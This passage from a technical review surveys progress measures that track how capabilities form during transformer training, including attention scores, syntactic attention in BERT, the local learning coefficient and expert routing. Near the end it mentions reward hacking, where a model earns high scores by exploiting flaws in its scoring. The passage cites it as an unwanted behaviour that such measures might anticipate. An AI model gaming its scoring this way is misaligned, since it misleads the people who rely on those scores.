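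A researcher could use clamped runs to see which part of the circuit a new dataset makes harder to learn, without training through the whole plateau. Singh and colleagues estimate that each iteration takes about three times as much compute as a progress measure, since the network has to be trained and not just run. But the isolated parts learn much faster than the full circuit, so the total compute can still be small. The method depends on knowing what ideal attention looks like, which is easy in a sequence of five tokens with one correct label but much harder in ordinary text. Earlier work on masked language models intervened less directly, by adding a term to the loss.

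### From millions of weights to three numbers

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplify the problem further. They also use sequences of items and labels followed by a repeated item, but with random vectors and a simplified two-layer transformer. Each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two, so information from different sources stays separate.

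If the vectors have D entries, this network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large D is. They describe the network's state with 19 numbers called pseudo-parameters: 3 for the first attention layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

The proof relies on symmetry. All weights start at zero, and the distribution of the data doesn't change when the item vectors, the label vectors or the position vectors are rotated. The average gradient therefore can't favour one direction within these vectors over another. It can only change how strongly the network connects each type of information with each other type, and there are 19 such connections.

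Only three of them grew large in the experiments, and together they make up an induction circuit:

- α₃ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β₂ makes the repeated item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
- γ₃ sends that label to the output.

The team then fixed the other 16 directions at zero and trained only these three. The circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner, so in this setting the other 16 did not help it form.

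These three numbers come closer than any attention score to a complete description of the circuit's progress. The output weights have to move first. When all weights are zero, the output is zero wherever the network attends, so changing the attention doesn't affect the loss and only the output weights receive a gradient. Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers emerge in a fixed order and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context would roughly quadruple the time.

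The proof requires strong assumptions: the weights start at exactly zero, the gradients are averaged over all possible data, and the data has perfect rotational symmetry. Experiments did confirm the 19-number structure in a network trained with ordinary noisy gradients. A similar pattern appeared in a more standard two-layer transformer, but it was visible only after the weight matrices were rewritten in terms of the learned vectors for tokens and positions. Text has no such symmetry, so we should not expect a language model's training to stay within 19 directions.

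### The Attention Progress Measure

An attention measure can give some warning if the right pattern starts to form well before the network can use it. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports such a case in a one-layer transformer with a single head.

The main task is a moving sum modulo 17. The network takes 16 numbers as input and outputs 16 more. The first output repeats the first input, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at that position and the one before it. If the inputs begin 3, 5, 14, the correct outputs begin 3, 8, 2. Each training step used 256 new sequences, so training and test loss were nearly equal.

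The network soon learned to copy the first number, but the loss then hardly moved for a while before dropping abruptly. In the finished network, each output attends to the one or two inputs it depends on. The Attention Progress Measure is the share of attention that falls on these positions:

APM = (sum of |A| over the relevant positions) / (sum of |A| over all positions),

where A is the attention score for a pair of positions. The absolute values are necessary because the network uses linear attention, which allows negative scores. If an output has scores of 0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and the first two belong to the relevant inputs, the measure is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8.

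Evenly spread attention would give a value of about 0.08 on this task. Over the whole run, the measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss barely decreased. Gopalani and Hu plot the curve but describe its value just before the drop only as "nontrivial". They propose no threshold. A lead of at most about a hundred steps would be short by the standards of grokking.

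The rule of this task determines which positions are relevant, so a researcher could choose them before training. On some of the other tasks, the choice of what to track depended more on the finished network. For example, when the task was to count how often each number occurs, Gopalani and Hu trained two layers but tracked attention only in the first, because a clear pattern appeared consistently there.

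### Biasing attention towards or away from the target

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention during training. From a chosen step onwards, they multiplied the scores at the relevant positions by a constant, except at the first output. If 8 per cent of the attention falls on those positions, multiplying their scores by 10 raises the share to 47 per cent, and multiplying them by 0.2 lowers it to about 2 per cent.

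Constants above 1 shortened the plateau, whether the change began at the start of training or at step 25, 50 or 75. Constants of 0.2 and 0.5, applied from the start, made it much longer. The capability therefore appeared sooner when the measured quantity was raised and later when it was lowered, which has been shown for few of the signals in earlier studies.

However, multiplying the scores also strengthens the relevant inputs in everything the later layers receive, so it may give the network part of the answer, as Mallinar and colleagues' circulant inputs did.

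A further experiment partly addresses this concern. Gopalani and Hu froze parts of a trained network and trained the rest from a random start. When they froze the embeddings and the weights that determine attention, the network learned quickly, with no noticeable plateau. The plateau remained when they froze the layer of neurons, or the embeddings and output layer. Learning where to attend therefore appears to be the main cause of the delay on this task.

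This agrees with the clamping results of Singh and colleagues, who also removed the plateau by supplying the complete match. But neither study included runs that start to form the right attention and then fail, so they provide no evidence on false alarms.

Gopalani and Hu also found two signs of the plateau that can be measured without knowing the target attention. Within about 50 steps, the network was repeating the same number in roughly 80 per cent of neighbouring outputs. Its internal activations at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both values started to fall while the loss was still nearly flat. In the running totals task, where neighbouring answers always differ, the network overused a few numbers without placing them side by side, so Gopalani and Hu measured the variety of its outputs instead of repetition.

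The same collapse occurs at the beginning of language-model training. In the open model OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, the average similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and 0.43 by step 600. In four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, it rose above 0.9 within a few steps of training. The recovery in OLMo-2 comes too early to be much help in predicting when any particular later ability will form.

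## Language models: grammar, loss-landscape measures and expert routing

Unlike the moving sum, ordinary text has no simple rule for where a model should attend, but grammar can partly substitute for one because it links each word to certain others. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) used these links to follow the training of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text.

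### Attention that follows grammar

In a dependency parse, every word except the main one has a parent, which is the word it modifies or completes. In "the old dog chased two cats", the parent of "old" is "dog" and the parent of "cats" is "chased". Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads in trained BERT models specialize in one kind of link, such as the link between adjectives and their nouns or between verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

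To measure how well attention heads track grammatical structure, researchers derived a parse from the attention of the best heads and compared it with the annotated parses of 1,000 newspaper documents. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of words matched to the right grammatical parent. Researchers can compute it at any checkpoint without the fully trained network, but they need annotated sentences and must already know that heads tend to specialize in grammatical relations.

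Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so guessing would get about 50 per cent of pairs right.

They defined the onset of a jump as the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply. For a measure f and an interval Δ, it is the step t that maximizes

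[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

Suppose the attachment score is 10, 12, 14, 45 and 48 per cent at steps 5,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000. At step 15,000, the next gain is 31 points and the previous one was 2, a difference of 29. The difference is 0 at step 10,000 and −28 at step 20,000. The onset is therefore step 15,000, the last measurement before the jump. This definition can only be applied afterwards, because finding the maximum difference requires the later scores.

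In all three training runs, the attachment score jumped just as the loss began a steep drop, which Chen and colleagues place at 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP began to jump only after that. The structure therefore appeared before the grammatical ability, but too late to predict the drop in loss. The jumps remained when the team replaced accuracy with continuous scores, so the scoring artefact that Schaeffer and colleagues described doesn't explain them.

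The attachment score is less useful for comparing models. Across training runs with different random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of syntactic attention and the model's capabilities.

### Suppressing the structure during training

That lack of correlation was one reason to doubt that the structure mattered at all, so the team changed it during training. They added a term to the loss:

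L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(i, j).

Here L_BERT is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes attention between linked words and a negative λ rewards it. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the team trained each model further on these tasks before testing it. The averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps were as follows:

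| Attention between linked words | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the penalty on throughout training, neither the structure nor grammatical ability showed a clear onset. The intervention is strong because it acted on the measured quantity during training and the capability changed with it. But Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The penalized model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, which keeps about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, and they acknowledge that it eventually represented some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty also discourages BERT from attending to the words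 that grammar depends on, so some of the damage may come from lost information and not from the missing structure.

Rewarding the structure improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later. By step 100,000, the ordinary model gave the hidden words about 1.9 times (e^0.62) as much probability as the rewarded one did, although the two scored equally on BLiMP. A higher value of this measure therefore isn't always better.

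When the team suppressed the structure, the loss also turned downwards earlier, at around step 6,000. They take this as a sign that BERT has a competing strategy, which it learns sooner if it can't use grammatical links. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000, before this turn, made the structure appear sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Longer suppression made the jump later and weaker, and eventually prevented it. The models were worst when the penalty ended during the transition to the other strategy.

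The small gain from 3,000 steps of suppression deserves less weight because Chen and colleagues chose that length from several for having the lowest test loss at step 100,000. The gain was also no longer significant after longer training.

### The local learning coefficient

The attachment score depends on a theory of what the network should learn, in this case grammar. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the degeneracy of the loss landscape around the current weights, which requires no such theory. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, and it is degenerate if the weights can change in some directions without changing the loss.

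The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this through volume. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the previous formula.) Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at a minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. With a single weight w and a minimum at zero, the volume is just a length:

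| Loss near the minimum | Range of w within ε | Effect of making ε 10,000 times smaller | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | range shrinks 100-fold | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | range shrinks 10-fold | 1/4 |
| unaffected by w | all nearby values | no change | 0 |

When several weights affect the loss separately, their contributions add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The coefficient is therefore something like half the number of weights the network effectively uses, and a lower value means a more degenerate landscape and a simpler model. It doesn't measure steepness, so a loss of 100w² has the same coefficient as w², although its curvature is a hundred times greater.

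Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by sampling:

1. Record the loss at the checkpoint.
2. From there, take many small steps that combine three things: a move that lowers the loss, random noise and a weak pull back towards the checkpoint.
3. Average the loss along this walk and subtract the loss at the checkpoint.
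4. Multiply the difference by nβ, a constant that sets how strongly the walk favours low loss over random movement.

In a degenerate landscape the walk passes through many points with low loss, so the difference is small. In the simple cases, if the pull back to the checkpoint is negligible, the walk's average loss is 1/(2nβ) on w² and 1/(4nβ) on w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values listed in the table.

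For their language model, nβ was 100/ln 100, or about 21.7. If the loss were 4.0 at a checkpoint and averaged 5.5 on the walk, the estimate would be about 33. The team ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took around 200 hours on one graphics processor for a model with only 3 million weights. Later runs with fewer walks took about two hours on Google's specialized chips.

The estimates also need care because, in theory, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable values with a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint, but they had to tune the step size, the noise and the pull. They warn that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

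### Stages in two small transformers

The team divided training into stages at the plateaus of the coefficient, the points where it briefly stops rising or falling. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. With n examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ ln n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.00 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.99 and a coefficient of 30. With 10,000 examples, the second solution's first term is 100 lower but its second term is 184 higher, so the learner stays with the simpler solution. With 50,000 examples, the first term is 500 lower and the second is 216 higher, so the learner prefers the second solution. The switch happens at about 20,000 examples. A smooth increase in data can therefore cause a sudden switch to a solution with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues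 use this as an analogy and say its connection to ordinary training is not yet understood.

They studied two transformers. The first had two attention layers and no layers of neurons, and learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. The second, with about 50,000 weights, learned linear regression in context. Each of its sequences contained pairs (x, y) produced by a new linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict y for the next x. The coefficient divided each run into five stages:

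| Stage | Training steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0 to 900 | learns which token usually follows the current one |
| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language 5 | after 17,000 | none found |
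| Regression 1 | 0 to 1,000 | learns the best prediction that ignores the context, which is zero |
| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | learns to use the context |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000 to 126,000, then to 320,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights that rescale its activations go to zero |
| Regression 5 | after 320,000 | none found |

The team used a separate measurement for each match. For the first language stage, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training text, which matched most closely around the end of the stage. For the second, they found that deleting the model's information about position began to raise the test loss. For the third and fourth, they used attention scores like those of Olsson and colleagues.

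The regression model gives the clearest example of a change that the ordinary loss did not show. In stages 3 and 4, the model kept improving on typical sequences, so its test loss did not reveal that its in-context learning was getting worse on inputs larger than those it usually saw. The coefficient fell during these stages. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the vanishing weights left the output independent of many of the other weights.

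They also found early signs of the induction circuit in the language model. During stage 2, the heads that later became previous-token heads and induction heads began to write to and read from the same directions in the network's activations, before any measurable change in the attention patterns or the model's output. A prefix-matching score would therefore have missed this change. It is hidden progress in the strict sense, but the evidence comes from a measurement of the heads, not from the coefficient.

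The coefficient on its own shows only that something is changing. Researchers identified what was changing by looking for changes after the stage boundaries were known, and with enough different measurements, they could probably find a change in almost any stretch of training. Coincidence is less likely because similar boundaries appeared in runs with other seeds, and because several of the matched changes, such as the formation of induction heads, were already known to matter. Curvature statistics did not show clear boundaries in the regression model, so not every measure of the loss landscape would give this result.

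So far, the coefficient is of little use as a warning signal. The changes happen during the stages it marks out rather than after them, and the method finds the stage boundaries by smoothing the complete curve. Someone who saw a plateau at step 6,500 would have had no reason to expect in-context learning next. Hoogland and colleagues did not intervene on the coefficient, and they name a causal test as future work.

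### Expert routing in a model with 7 billion weights

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) worked on a much larger scale, analysing ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Both of the paper's measures use the router's choices as a record of which parts of the network handled a text.

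The first, pathway distance, compares two texts. For each text and layer, the team ranked the experts by their average routing weight and kept the top ones until their combined weight passed 0.7. If the weights are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, they keep the first three experts. They then counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn one text's list of experts into the other's. Suppose text A uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, and text B uses 3 and 5, then 9 and 2. Deleting expert 1 from A's first layer and replacing it with expert 2 in the second turns A's list into B's, so the distance is 2.

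The second measure, pathway consistency, compares how a single text is routed in neighbouring layers. Each expert has a vector in the router's weights. Li and colleagues averaged these vectors in each layer, weighted by how much the text used each expert, and computed the cosine similarity between the averages for neighbouring layers. Their published formula subtracts this similarity from 1, so higher values mean more erratic routing. But they interpret higher values in their results as smoother routing, so either the formula or the interpretation must have the sign reversed.

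They computed both measures on texts from OLMoE's own training data in four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They used only texts that the model had "memorized", meaning that their loss had become low and stayed close to its final value. To get benchmark scores, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions. The correlations with benchmark accuracy were:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
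|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

A useful loss should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, but neither loss did in all four areas. Li and colleagues conclude that their measures can track generalization with almost no extra computation and without test data.

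The correlations are less impressive than they look, because they include only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Judging by the published rank correlations, there were between four and six of these. The value for mathematics, for example, is 0.9487, which is what four checkpoints give when two of them tie and the rest are in perfect order. With so few points from a single run, the training step number would correlate with accuracy as well as either routing measure does. If accuracy went from 30 to 34, 41 and 45 per cent over four checkpoints, its correlation with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be 0.99. Comparing several models at the same training step would be a much better test.

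Pathway distance also changed direction during training. It started low because most texts took nearly the same route, rose as the model came to treat texts differently, and fell again after memorization. A low value can therefore mean either that the router has learned little or that related texts share computation, so anyone using the measure would need the history of the run as well as the current value.

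Li and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The distance between mathematical texts and code did not trend downward, so the fall within each area isn't just a general change in routing. Differences in how evenly the model spread its work among the experts explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in distance. The trend was the same with other cut-offs for choosing the experts.

### Was it grokking?

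Li and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence of grokking in the pretraining of a practical language model. They report that grokking is local, happening at different times for different kinds of data. This would show that grokking occurs well beyond arithmetic tables, but the evidence is weak for two reasons.

OLMoE was trained on most of its texts only about once, and a low loss on a text that the model hasn't yet been trained on can't come from memorizing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier studies might have called such a low loss generalization. OLMoE's training may therefore lack the memorization phase of grokking.

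The second problem is how they grouped the data. They put together test questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint, then matched each group with training texts on similar subjects. Accuracy within each group jumps at that checkpoint by definition. This grouping would produce jumps for any set of questions that a model learns at different times, even if its overall accuracy rose smoothly. The delay between memorization and the jump is more informative, and it was longer for texts that the model memorized later, but its length depends on which groups the matching procedure pairs.

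There is also a mathematical argument that simpler routing should improve generalization. It covers a model with one layer of experts and a fixed router, whereas OLMoE's routing changes during training, which is the team's central observation. The team didn't alter the routing to test whether benchmark performance would change.

### Monitoring generalization and identifying a circuit

Even if pathway distance tracked accuracy perfectly, it would not identify a circuit. Two mathematical texts may pass through the same experts because those experts carry out a general method or because they recognize mathematical notation, and the list of experts is the same in both cases. Someone deciding whether to continue a training run may not need to know which explanation is right, since an estimate of benchmark performance that takes little compute is useful either way, but the difference matters for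 predicting how the model will behave on inputs the benchmark leaves out.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, provide evidence that the two do not always go together. They trained transformers on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to others. The models had to combine two facts in one step. For example, a model given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Michelle is the bridge entity in this example. Training included every fact on its own, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in combined questions, and the test questions used those.

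An ordinary transformer struggles with this because it looks up facts in its early layers, and by the time it has found Michelle, it has passed the layers that store facts about her. He and colleagues therefore used a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. To see whether a model had found the bridge entity, they took activations from its middle layers and decoded them as if they were the final output. The share of questions for which this gives the right entity is a progress measure for the first half of the circuit. Using it requires knowing the bridge entity for each question, but not which weights compute it.

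In ordinary training, the model fitted its training questions by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right bridge entity consistently on test questions, but its final answers became stable only after a million steps. On this task, the first half of the circuit was visible hundreds of thousands of steps before the capability was complete, one of the longest lead times in this literature.

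The team then changed the training data in two ways:

| Combined questions added to training | High accuracy on test questions | Bridge entity found |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes, after a long delay | yes |
| Reserved facts in both first and second position | yes, within 300,000 steps | yes, for every correct answer |
| Reserved facts in second position only | yes, after a delay | no |

The second row shows a reasoning path that forms without the long wait of grokking. In the third, which He and colleagues call "fake grokking", accuracy follows the usual grokking curve, but the model gets its answers some other way. In that case, late generalization is not a sign that the circuit has formed, and a researcher waiting for the bridge entity to appear would miss a real rise in accuracy.

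Decoding the middle layers can fail to find a bridge entity that the model stores in a different form, so the third row could be a measurement failure. A second experiment makes this less likely. The team trained the finished models further on 2,000 new facts, together with 8,000 old ones. Models with the circuit could often combine a new fact with an old one straight away, if the new fact came first. The fake-grokked models memorized the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones. The internal difference predicted a difference in behaviour that the original test accuracy had not shown.

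Even with the real circuit, the models failed to complete the answer when the new fact came second, although they found the right bridge entity. All these results come from synthetic facts and transformers with shared layers, and He and colleagues tried only a few kinds of added data because each run can take more than a million steps. The results show that a circuit and high accuracy can occur separately, but not how often this happens in ordinary language models.

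### Three routes to larger models

Nanda and colleagues discussed how progress measures might work beyond small networks. Researchers could work out the full mechanism in the large model itself, borrow a partial mechanism from small models, or find measures that don't require humans to understand the mechanism. They wanted such measures partly to anticipate unwanted behaviour. They cite Pan and colleagues' 2022 finding that enlarging a model by as little as 30 per cent can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

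The first route is the most demanding. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one small network for modular addition, and they expected larger models to require automation. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024, researchers could extract interpretable features from models with billions of weights, using networks called sparse autoencoders that break activations down into simpler parts. Other groups have since traced circuits in fully trained language models. But Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and researchers' understanding of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A list of features is also not enough to compute restricted loss.

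Borrowing a partial mechanism has worked best for induction heads, where researchers use the same attention scores on models with a few million weights and on models with billions. Syntactic attention is similar, since Chen and colleagues applied an idea from finished models to new training runs. The risk is that a larger model, or one trained on different data, solves the task differently. The fake-grokked models illustrate this risk, since they differed from the others only in their training data.

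The third approach has been applied to the largest model in this section but gives the least specific information. Hoogland and colleagues present the local learning coefficient as an alternative when researchers don't know the mechanism in advance, though someone still has to interpret each change it detects. They report that work from 2025 has narrowed the search by computing the coefficient for separate parts of a network and for different kinds of data. The routing measures have so far been used only in retrospect, since Li and colleagues applied them to published checkpoints after OLMoE had finished training. These measures apply only to mixture-of-experts models, and the team leaves extending them to other designs for later work.

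All of these studies tracked abilities that developers want, such as grammar, in-context learning and benchmark accuracy. The closest to an unwanted development was the regression model's growing weakness on large inputs, which coincided with a change in the coefficient but couldn't be identified from it. Using the second route to anticipate a behaviour like reward hacking would require a small model that already has it, so that researchers know what to look for. The third route wouldn't require such a model, but a change in the coefficient or in routing looks the same whether or not developers want the new ability.
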